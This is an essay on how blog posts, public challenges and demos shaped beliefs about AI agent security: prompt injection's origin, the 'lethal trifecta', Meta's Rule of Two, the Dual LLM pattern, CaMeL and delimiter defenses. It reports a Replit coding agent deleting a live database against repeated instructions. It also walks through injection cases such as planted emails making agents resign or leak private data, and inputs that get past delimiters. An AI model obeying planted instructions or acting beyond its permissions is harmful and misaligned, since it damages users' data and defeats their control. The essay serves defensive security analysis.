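# How informal practitioner experiments shape beliefs about AI agent security

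## What is an informal experiment on agent security, and what can it show?

An informal experiment on AI agent security tests an agent, or a measure meant to protect one, and is published outside peer review as a blog post, forum thread, video, public challenge or code repository. Usually one person or a small team runs it. The best-known attack on agents got its common name from a blog post, and developers still get many of their beliefs about attacks and defenses from such material.

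An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that run commands on a computer, personal assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms, and wallet agents that sign transfers of money. The user states a goal and leaves most of the steps to the program, so a bad decision halfway through can cause damage before anyone checks.

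### Prompt injection and its disputed origin

Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's unread mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like a newsletter but includes a line near the bottom instructing any assistant that reads it to end its summary with a limerick about cheese. The program gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the newsletter as one long stretch of text. If the model treats the stranger's line as an instruction, it adds the limerick, and the attacker has changed its output just by sending an email, without breaking into any system.

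Attackers can use the same route to make more harmful requests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a planted email told the company's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation first released in January 2025, attributes the weakness to developers combining trusted instructions and untrusted data in a single model input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls such systems "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, and OpenAI considers the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

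The public history starts on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples of prompts for GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model for developers. Each was a request to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to skip the translation and print something silly. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old flaw in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, so that a visitor can type in a command of their own. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in April 2023 added a note that it looked extremely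 difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture.

That post also served as a running log of small experiments. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks in a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got around it. Other people suggested using a second model as a detector, and Marco Buono then wrote an input that targeted the detector too. On 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and strangers soon got it to issue absurd threats. A day later, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

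The security firm Preamble says it discovered prompt injection first. *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces emails in which the firm privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Its chief executive, Jon Cefalu, repeated the claim that September in a reader's comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022). The May date rests on Preamble's own documents. Firmer evidence comes from *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (2022), which Branch, Cefalu and colleagues submitted on 5 September, six days before Goodside's posts. Willison (2025) credits the Twitter account @himbodhisattva with coining the phrase "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022.

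Preamble probably found the flaw before Goodside and Willison did, and a pseudonymous tweet used the term "prompt injection" before Willison. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* says the company decided to keep its method private because the attack was so simple and effective. It also credits Willison with the name that stuck. Developers could try Goodside's examples within minutes, but they couldn't see the email Preamble had sent to OpenAI.

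### Defenses, threat models and success rates

A defense is any measure meant to stop an attack or limit its harm. It can be as simple as a sentence in the prompt telling the model to ignore instructions it finds in email, or it can restrict permissions so that an assistant that reads strangers' mail cannot send any. OpenAI's browser agent combines a model trained against known attacks, monitoring, safety instructions, and a request for user confirmation before certain consequential actions. NCSC advises designers to put more weight on fixed rules that limit what the system can do, because a filter on incoming text may miss an attack.

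Whether a defense works depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can do, knows and wants, and what the defender must protect. For the email assistant, the threat model might be that the attacker can send any number of messages, never sees the replies, and wants a password stored on the user's machine. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates three levels of knowledge: attackers who can inspect the model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only its final text. The paper assumes all three have plenty of computing power, because it is mainly concerned with whether a defense can be broken at all, not with how much computation that takes.

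The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. An average rate depends on which goals the testers choose. CAISI tested attacks with five different goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and found an average success rate of 57%. The rates for individual goals ranged from far below that average to well above it, and some goals were much more dangerous than others.

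The choice of attacks matters even more. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defense under test, while an adaptive attack is revised in response to that defense. CAISI ran both on an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using simulated office tasks from AgentDojo, a public test framework. The strongest attack already in the framework succeeded 11% of the time. A team of testers then wrote new attacks for that model, developing them on some tasks and measuring them on others they had held back, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

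Nasr and colleagues found the same gap across 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of it. Static attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that kept revising its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

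### What each kind of experiment observes

The simplest informal experiment is a demonstration that one attack works on one system. In July 2026, for instance, Willison wrote up a demonstration by Ayush Paul in which a specially built website got Anthropic's Claude chatbot to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Posts like this report a success but usually leave out the failed attempts and the share of users exposed. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability, so trying the attack now would not show whether it worked then.

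In a public challenge, the owner of a system invites strangers to break it. This produces a count of attempts and successes, and unlike a fixed list of attacks, the participants can change their approach when something fails. It is harder to know who took part and how hard they tried. Some challenges are one person's project, like the one in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant. Others are closer to formal research. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a challenge with over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though the number of successes differed sharply between models.

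In a home-made benchmark, someone collects or writes a list of attacks, runs them against one or more models, and calculates the success rate. This allows comparisons that a single demonstration cannot support, but the test is usually static, and the rate is accurate only if the scoring is. Nasr and colleagues checked every one of their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none had been counted because of a scoring error. CAISI had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's attack scenarios even though academic specialists built it, so a home-made benchmark needs at least as much checking.

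A demo repository contains the code for an attack, often with a small agent to run it against, so others can rerun and change the attack, which they can't do with a screenshot. Academics also release attack code. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), for example, came with code for assembling attacks on GPT-3 from interchangeable parts. If the same person built both the attack and the agent it targets, though, a successful run shows that an agent built that way is vulnerable, but not whether people build agents that way.

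Readers use first-person accounts of accidents as evidence much as they use experiments, though the accounts are not strictly experiments because nobody planned the accidents. They record harm in real use, which other kinds of informal evidence mostly do not. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, although the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Such accounts seldom establish the cause, however. Wang and colleagues point out that a deletion could come from a careless mistake by the model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, each of which needs a different fix.

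### One success and many failures

In all five kinds, one successful attack proves that a hole exists under the conditions tested, but no number of failed attacks can rule out a better one. Security researchers knew about this asymmetry long before language models.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2016) argues that calling a system secure means claiming that certain bad things will never happen to it. A break-in would refute that claim, but a year without one does not confirm it, because a break-in may still come. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those years neither show that the password is safe nor refute the people who say it is unsafe.

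Herley then distinguishes two kinds of security advice that are easily confused. "This measure is enough to keep you safe" is a claim of sufficiency, and a single successful attack can refute it. "Without this measure you are not safe" is a claim of necessity. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, but no one can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding precautions, but no observation can show that a precaution is unnecessary.

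Posts about agent security often make testable claims, but they also often give advice that no counterexample could refute. If a post claims that a certain line in the prompt stops prompt injection, a reader with a counterexample can disprove it in an afternoon. If the post says only that every agent must have that line, there is nothing to disprove, and such advice can accumulate for years without anyone learning which items work.

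Herley also explains that a security claim can be made falsifiable by specifying a period, a population or a class of attack, and the difference the security measure should make there. Nobody can disprove the claim that "a sufficiently motivated attacker will get in", because nobody can show that an attacker who failed was motivated enough.

Failed attacks cannot establish that an agent is secure, but they can put an upper limit on how often a defined set of attacks succeeds. If *n* independent attempts with the same chance of success all fail, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for that chance is about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). Wang and colleagues apply this formula to their reruns of reported accidents, where 15 runs without harm still allow a harm rate of up to about 20%, and 30 runs allow up to 11%. A thousand failed attempts would lower the limit to roughly 0.4%.

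The ceiling applies only to more attempts of the same sort, and an attacker looks for whatever the tester's list left out rather than sampling from it at random. The figure for prompt sandwiching was 1% on one set of attacks and above 95% on another, and each measurement was sound for the attacks it covered. Similarly, in the summer of 2026, a test commissioned by a vendor recorded no successful injections against its coding agent. Within weeks, Willison was discussing an outside researcher's attack that got past the same safeguard. As a reader pointed out, the attack did not rely on the model obeying planted instructions, so strictly speaking it did not contradict the vendor's result, though that may not have reassured the agent's users.

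### Results that change between runs and versions

A successful attack on ordinary software is fairly solid evidence, because an exploit that works on one build will, timing quirks aside, work on the same build tomorrow. An agent's behavior depends on a model's output, which can vary even when nothing else has changed. A screenshot of one successful attack is equally consistent with an attack that works nine times in ten and one that worked once in two hundred tries, with the 199 failures left out of the post. Both attacks expose a hole, but a developer deciding what to fix first would want to know the success rate.

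A few failed attempts are also weak evidence that an agent is secure. If an attack works 1% of the time, ten tries in a row will all fail in about nine cases out of ten, and the tester may report in good faith that the agent resisted. An attacker who can send 300 emails at that success rate has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times each, the average success rate for the five goals rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to nearly 100% if every attack had worked in 57% of tries, so some combinations of task and attack must have failed nearly every time while others succeeded almost at once. Repetition helps an attacker a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and an average of single tries doesn't show which.

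An agent's surroundings vary too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting attacks on agents, lists what a full description of an agent may need: its permissions, memory state, tools and their versions, and connections to other agents. Agents assemble many of these while running, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed in any test. A tester trying to repeat someone else's result may also be unknowingly working with a different system.

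Developers sometimes change a model without changing the name users see. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had moved all users of its Atlas browser agent to a newly trained model, but the product kept its name. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name. CAISI found the upgrade significantly more robust than its predecessor against the attacks that earlier tests had used. A blog post from that autumn that says only that an attack worked or failed on "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could be about either version.

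## How does a blog post become something the field believes?

Most people who read about an attack on an agent never try it, and once the vendor has patched the product they can't. They have to decide from the report alone whether to believe it. Reports that become common knowledge tend to follow a similar route. Someone publishes a demonstration that readers can picture or rerun, and someone, often a different person, gives that kind of attack a memorable name. Writers collect similar cases under that name, journalists explain the attack to a wider public, and eventually researchers cite it and companies include it in their guidance. A claim can gain a lot of authority this way without anyone running another experiment.

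### Witnesses who were not in the room

Experimenters had to convince people who hadn't seen their work long before software existed. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) examines how the natural philosopher Robert Boyle won belief for his air pump experiments around 1660. The pump was expensive, unreliable and prone to leaks, and only a handful existed in the following decade. Boyle could show an experiment to members of the Royal Society, and he could publish instructions for repeating it, but few people managed to. After five or six years he had heard of only one or two pumps that others had got working. "Virtual witnessing" mattered more. This is Shapin's term for reporting an experiment in such detail that absent readers can picture it and feel no need to watch or repeat it.

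Boyle worked hard at this. He wrote long sentences full of details about his experiments, and apologized for them. His engravings showed the particular pump he used rather than a generic one, and one shows a dead mouse in the glass vessel. He reported leaks and failed trials, partly so that readers would trust him not to hide inconvenient results, and he kept his observations separate from his interpretations.

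Screenshots let readers of posts about agents see the results of an experiment for themselves. In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs tested an agent connected to GitHub, the code-hosting site, through a tool that could read a user's public and private projects and propose changes to them. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the screenshots, which are clear enough for a reader without security training to see what went wrong. In the first, someone has posted a request on a public project's issue page, asking that the project's author get more recognition. In the next, the agent reports that it has done this. The last shows the agent's proposed change, visible to anyone, which describes the author's private projects, including one about a planned move to South America.

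A screenshot captures one moment, and a video starts and stops where its maker chose. A log that lists every tool the agent used, with the inputs and results, is closest to Boyle's long-winded reports. If the log is complete, it is also the most useful of the three for working out why the agent acted as it did. People can edit or fake all three, and even an honest recording seldom includes the failed attempts. Boyle published his, a practice that blog posts have mostly dropped.

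Robert Boyle's readers found it easier to believe his experiments than to repeat them. Readers of a blog post about an AI agent can often repeat the experiment easily, but once the vendor fixes the flaw, the post's screenshots are nearly the only evidence left.

### Naming the lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users against combining three features in one agent:

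- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

An email assistant has all three almost by definition, since it reads a private inbox, strangers can write to it, and it sends messages. The outward channel is often less obvious than sending messages. For example, an agent that displays an image from a web address can leak stolen data by including it in the address.

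In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (April 2023) had already argued that an agent with access to sensitive data must not be able to make unrestricted web requests, especially after reading untrusted text. In 2025 he mainly added a name for the idea and a longer list of cases.

He chose the label with some care. In the notes to his August 2025 talk, Willison calls coining terms one of his "weirder hobbies" and explains why he thought "prompt injection" had gone wrong. Many people had never heard of SQL injection, so they guessed that the term meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which he calls jailbreaking. Developers who made that mistake often ignored the problem, because they saw a chatbot saying something embarrassing as its vendor's concern. Willison's lesson was that people who hear a new term guess its meaning instead of looking it up. "Lethal trifecta"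 leaves them nothing to guess from, so he hoped they would search for the three things and find his post. (A title like *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, which he had used in May 2023, works the other way, since people can repeat the conclusion without opening the post.)

Willison's June post also listed 17 products or features in which he had seen reports of this kind of theft. The list ran from ChatGPT in April 2023 to three from the preceding few weeks, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's tool and GitLab's chatbot. Each had been a separate news story about a separate company, but listed together they looked like one recurring design mistake.

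### What the name claims

The trifecta combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent missing any one of the three features can't be used to steal data in this way. This is close to true by definition, since an attacker needs data to steal, a way to give the agent instructions and a way to get the data out. The list of exploits also supports it, since Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outward channel.

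It is hard to know whether a channel is closed. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, trusted any address under a certain Microsoft Teams domain, and a researcher found one that forwarded requests to outside sites.

The other claim, in Willison's words, is that an attacker can "easily trick" an agent with all three features into sending out private data. His 17 cases show that such attacks worked on real products from well-funded companies, which is much better evidence than an attack on a toy agent. But a list of only successful attacks can't show how easy they were. Later in the same post, Willison more cautiously gave the model a "very good chance" of obeying the attacker's instructions.

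Later measurements suggest that how easily an attack succeeds depends heavily on how many times the attacker tries. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for one of its older models, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. Adaptive attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The challenge in which 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret is also evidence against "easily". The word was too strong as a general claim, though that may not matter to an attacker who can try a hundred times for free.

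Willison himself has made the main objection to the trifecta, which is that it covers only data theft. An agent that reads a malicious web page can delete files or damage a system without leaking anything, and removing its outward channel would not prevent that. He is also uneasy about relying on users to apply the rule. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into AI models, encourages people to mix tools from different sources, which leaves them to check for dangerous combinations themselves. In June he told users that the only way to stay safe was to avoid the combination, but in August he said it was unreasonable to ask this of them. Both statements seem right, so giving the danger a name is probably not enough to protect people.

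### Into the press and the papers

The Economist mentioned the trifecta in the subtitle of an article on 22 September 2025. Its AI writer, Alex Hern, had interviewed Willison for the piece. Willison (2025), in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, called it the clearest explanation he had seen in a mainstream publication. The article's early example of prompt injection was a customer-service bot at the delivery company DPD that swore when customers told it to. By Willison's definition that is jailbreaking, because the customers typed the commands themselves, so even this article confused the two terms in the way he had been trying to avoid.

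A second article, The Economist's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI’s ‘lethal trifecta’*, followed within a week. It recommended overbuilding, as Victorian engineers did with bridges because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison replied in *How to stop AI’s “lethal trifecta”* that this is the wrong approach to security, because if 1% of attacks can get through, an attacker will find that 1%. Unlike poor-quality iron, an attacker deliberately looks for weak points. His argument is strong when the attacker is determined, but extra layers of defense would still reduce the harm done by people who give up after a few tries.

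By then the name was circulating among people who had probably never seen the original post. *Can AI Ever Be Secure?*, a thread on the general-interest Straight Dope message board, quoted the first Economist article, which did credit Willison. *The “Lethal Trifecta”* (Krohn, 2025), the episode notes of a data science podcast, credited the phrase to The Economist on 3 October.

Researchers had been quicker, and *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) lists the post in its references with an access date of 21 June, five days after it appeared. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) cites it among many blog reports of attacks on products such as Bing Chat and Slack's AI, so the formal literature now includes the demonstrations as well as the name.

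Willison's choice of a name whose meaning can't be guessed seems to have helped preserve the term's definition, but it has done less to preserve his credit for it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, names him and gives his three conditions accurately. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) gives the same three conditions but attributes the term to "the industry". *ASTELD* (2026) credits a Microsoft security analysis of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and broadens the third condition to include acting on external services as well as communicating with them.

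The claim has also become stronger as it was repeated. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) cites Willison for the statement that an agent with all three features is "unconditionally exploitable". He wrote "easily", which was already too strong, and his post mentions ways to make an attack less likely. The paper proposes a sensible rule. In its example company, an agent that can read the database may not also send outside email or make web requests, and the system removes the outward permission if it finds both. That rule depends only on the weaker claim that removing one feature prevents the theft, so the exaggeration does no harm here, but it could mislead a reader who took it as a measured result.

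Journalists have kept grouping cases together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) presented four attacks by four research teams, all within ten days in July 2026, as a single flaw. A month earlier, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a conference talk in which Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". Willison had admitted this on his blog in 2022, and by 2026 it was an ordinary thing to hear at a security conference.

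### Meta's Rule of Two

On 31 October 2025 Meta turned the trifecta into advice for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names two inspirations, Willison's post and a similar rule that the makers of the Chromium browser follow when writing code that handles untrustworthy input. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

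- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. By adding it, Meta extended the trifecta beyond data theft, which answered Willison's main objection to his own idea. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a reliable check, such as a person's approval.

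Meta gives the example of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message tells the bot to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer can restrict C by having a person approve each draft or by limiting the bot to trusted recipients. An agent may also change its permitted pair partway through a session. For example, it could browse the internet first and then open internal systems with its outward communication switched off.

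These designs are hypothetical, and Meta's post gives no attack success rates for them. The case for the Rule of Two rests on reasoning about what an attack needs and on the poor record of the alternatives. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, read the post alongside Nasr and colleagues' results on 12 broken defenses and judged the rule the best practical advice available. That is a fair reading, but the experiments show only that filters and trained resistance fail, not how well agents built to the rule resist attacks.

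Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked each pair of properties as "safe", including A with C, even though an agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do damage without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered on the forum Hacker News that B covers any sensitive system, private or not. Under that definition, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, as in a tightly sealed test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

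Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it less simple. If B includes everything whose alteration would hurt the user, a developer has to decide which systems those are before applying the rule, and that decision is much of the difficult security work. Meta acknowledges other limits. A user may approve a warning without reading it, and some of the agents people most want, such as ones that work unattended in the background, are hard to fit within the rule.

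### From a blog sketch to CaMeL

Willison's April 2023 post proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which he had not tested, as a way to build an email assistant that could withstand prompt injection. The pattern later reached the research literature without a dramatic demonstration or a magazine article.

The design uses two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software that passes messages between them. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a label. The privileged model sees only the label and requests a summary of the text stored under it. The quarantined model writes the summary, which the controller stores under a second label. The privileged model then tells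 the controller to show the user the text stored under the second label. A malicious email may corrupt the summary, but neither the email nor the summary reaches the model that can send mail. The quarantined model may pass an answer directly to the privileged model only if software can check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into a malicious website.

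Two years later, the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* built on this design in a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, quotes the paper's assessment of his design. The paper kept the separation between the two models and called it a significant step forward, but it also identified a flaw that was new to Willison. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan correctly.

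CaMeL deals with this by having the privileged model write its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted, and a policy can block the email or ask the user first. The researchers say this does not fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them all.

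CaMeL also supplied measurements. Narisetty and colleagues report that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that models process and vendors charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens. These figures are only for CaMeL; the same comparison lists the cost of the Dual LLM pattern as "design only".

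In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues included Dual LLM among the six patterns they recommended in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They come from organizations including IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, the firm behind the GitHub demonstration, so the people who publish attacks and the people who write papers overlap. They credit Willison, keep his two models and his labels, and rename the controller an orchestrator. In another of their patterns, a separate model examines each document and returns something as limited as a yes or no. They treat this pattern as a special case of Willison's.

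Five of the paper's ten case studies use Dual LLM, including an email and calendar assistant and a software engineering agent. The case studies set out a threat model and compare possible designs, so they show where the pattern might fit rather than how often it stops an attack. The researchers acknowledge that an agent built this way can no longer take on arbitrary tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for CaMeL and similar systems comes mostly from static tests. The defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in static tests. Narisetty's group ran a small adaptive test on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against fixed rules. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defense in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used only one small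 model and one handwritten attack template.

Dual LLM has still been more useful than most security advice, because Willison described it precisely enough that others could construct a case in which it fails. They then built a better design.

### What three forums talk about

Papers and company guidance record what researchers and vendors took from these posts. The evidence about ordinary developers is patchier, and much of it comes from forums. *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues, 2026) analyses 383 comments about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, written between June 2021 and March 2025. Of these, 193 came from Reddit, 170 from Hacker News and 20 from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The researchers had collected 14,253 comments from the three sites, narrowed them to 3,360 by searching for 266 security terms, and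 reached the final 383 through further filtering and reading by hand. Software sorted these into 11 groups of similar meaning, which the researchers read and combined into four areas of concern: training data that might leak or contain malicious material, insecure code, licensing, and misplaced trust.

Hacker News users often cited research papers, preprints and news reports. Stack Overflow users discussed specific code and how to fix it, while Reddit users mixed technical criticism with personal opinion and ethics. Users' concerns also differed by forum. Hacker News accounted for 44% of the sample but 54% of the comments about insecure code, and it had more references to deliberate attacks, such as planting bad code for a model to learn from. Reddit accounted for half the sample and about two-thirds of the comments on licensing and on trust. Prompt injection came up on the forums, but less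 often than poisoned training data.

If these habits hold for agents, a blog post or paper is most likely to be linked and argued about on Hacker News, where Ayzenberg answered Willison. The study can't confirm this, because its comments stop three months before the trifecta post and concern a coding assistant, and the researchers did not establish whether the differences between forums were statistically significant. They also had too many candidate Reddit comments to read, so they kept only those containing one of six words, such as "leak" or "privacy", that had proved reliable on the other two sites. This would have excluded comments that described an attack in other words.

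More basically, the study measures discussion rather than belief. It misses people who read a thread without commenting, and people who post a worry may keep using the tool exactly as before. The final dataset omits usernames, so the 383 comments could come from far fewer people.

### Documented and assumed influence

Some of the influence of Willison's posts is documented. Meta names the trifecta as an inspiration, and CaMeL explains what it took from Dual LLM and why it changed the design. Archestra, a software company, says it built on the Dual LLM pattern and presents the trifecta as the problem it set out to solve. This shows that at least one vendor adopted the idea, though a vendor's account of its own product is poor evidence that the product works.

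Other influence is hard to show. Vendors did change their products after researchers reported the flaws on Willison's list, but they were responding to particular reports, most of them made before the trifecta had a name. OpenAI may well have developed the "logged out mode" in its Atlas browser without drawing on the trifecta. The mode, available when Atlas launched in October 2025, lets the agent work without the user's credentials, which is consistent with the trifecta's advice. But Willison describes the technique as already tried and tested, and the parts he quotes from an explanation by Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, don't mention the trifecta.

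The name caught on, but companies did not necessarily follow the advice. The September 2025 Economist article that brought the trifecta to a mass readership reported that the industry was doing the opposite, releasing powerful new tools with all three features built in.

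## Do delimiters stop prompt injection?

Delimiters are symbols that mark where a piece of text begins and ends, such as quotation marks or a row of backticks. Developers often hear that they can protect a model from prompt injection by putting delimiters around any text a stranger may have written and telling the model to treat everything inside them as data. This takes a few minutes to add and costs almost nothing to run. Two tests of this defense got very different results, though both are probably right. One found that models using delimiters withstood about 90% of attacks, while the other found that attackers could get past them more than 95% of the time.

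### The course and the rebuttal

The idea goes back to September 2022, when Goodside suggested putting untrusted text in quotation marks. In 2023 the advice gained a more official source, *ChatGPT Prompt Engineering for Developers*, a video course that the teaching company DeepLearning.AI made with OpenAI. Its presenters, Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng, used a prompt that asked the model to summarize the text between two rows of backticks. That text contained an instruction to write a poem about panda bears instead. The course said that because of the delimiters, "the model kind of knows" that it should summarize the instruction rather than follow it.

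In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, Willison (2023) called this part of the course very misleading. As far as he knew, it was the first time OpenAI had published a proposed solution to prompt injection, so developers had reason to trust it.

Willison first tried the course's own example, and it worked. The model reported that the instructor had changed the instructions. He then wrote two inputs of his own. The first contained the delimiter, so that the untrusted text seemed to end early, and the model wrote the poem. A developer can prevent this by stripping delimiters from the input or generating random ones for each request, so his second input used none. It made the summary look finished and then asked for something else, and the model wrote another poem.

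Two examples were enough to refute the claim that delimiters stop prompt injection. The second was more useful because it showed that random delimiters, the obvious fix, would not work either. A developer who had read only the first could have switched to random delimiters and assumed the problem was solved.

Willison's examples could not show how often such attacks work. He showed one output for each input, on one company's model, with a harmless poem as the goal. He also didn't run his attacks without delimiters, so he couldn't tell whether the delimiters made the model harder to attack. His claim that "This doesn't work" is too strong if it means that delimiters have no effect. He had just seen the course's attack fail on a prompt with delimiters, although he didn't check whether it would have failed without them.

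### Why the boundary is only more text

The advice seems plausible because similar boundaries work elsewhere. People can read a quoted order without obeying it, and a database can keep commands separate from data because ordinary software enforces the boundary.

A language model contains no software that enforces delimiters. As Willison explained in his rebuttal, the model receives its whole input as a list of integers, one for each token. The developer's instructions, the delimiters and the untrusted text are all in that list. The model may have learned that text between certain symbols is usually material to work on rather than instructions to follow, but other text in the list can outweigh this tendency.

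Chat models also have official boundaries called role tags, which label each stretch of input as coming from the user, a tool, or the model's own earlier reasoning. The provider's software adds the tags and normally prevents users from typing working copies, so they should be harder to forge than a developer's backticks. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated whether models rely on these tags.

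The researchers took neutral text from the web, wrapped identical passages in each of the role tags, and trained a simple classifier to recognize the tag from the model's internal activity. Since only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. As expected, the classifier scored the model's reasoning high as reasoning. The scores hardly changed when the researchers removed every tag or labeled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal activity depended more on the text sounding like reasoning than on how it was labeled.

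The same thing happened with planted commands. The researchers hid a command in a web page and introduced it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that it came from the user. The more strongly the classifier identified the command as the user's words, the more often the model carried it out. This correlation doesn't by itself prove that the confusion makes the model obey, but it fits the rest of their evidence well.

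If a model treats even its official tags as one clue among several, it will probably treat a developer's homemade markers the same way. Delimiters should then lower the success rate of ordinary attacks, but an attacker who keeps looking for stronger clues should still get through.

In the short comment *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Willison (2026) read the paper as confirming that models cannot make this distinction. That goes a little further than the evidence. Ye and his coauthors expect injection defense to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception, which leaves open whether future models might achieve it.

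*StruQ* tried to give models a better boundary by putting the developer's prompt and the untrusted data into separate parts of a special format, then training the model to ignore instructions planted in the data. This significantly improved resistance in the paper's own tests. Nasr and colleagues later attacked StruQ with a model that improved through practice, and they got StruQ to produce the forbidden phrase in every case they tried, so the training had made the model more resistant without guaranteeing that it would ignore planted instructions.

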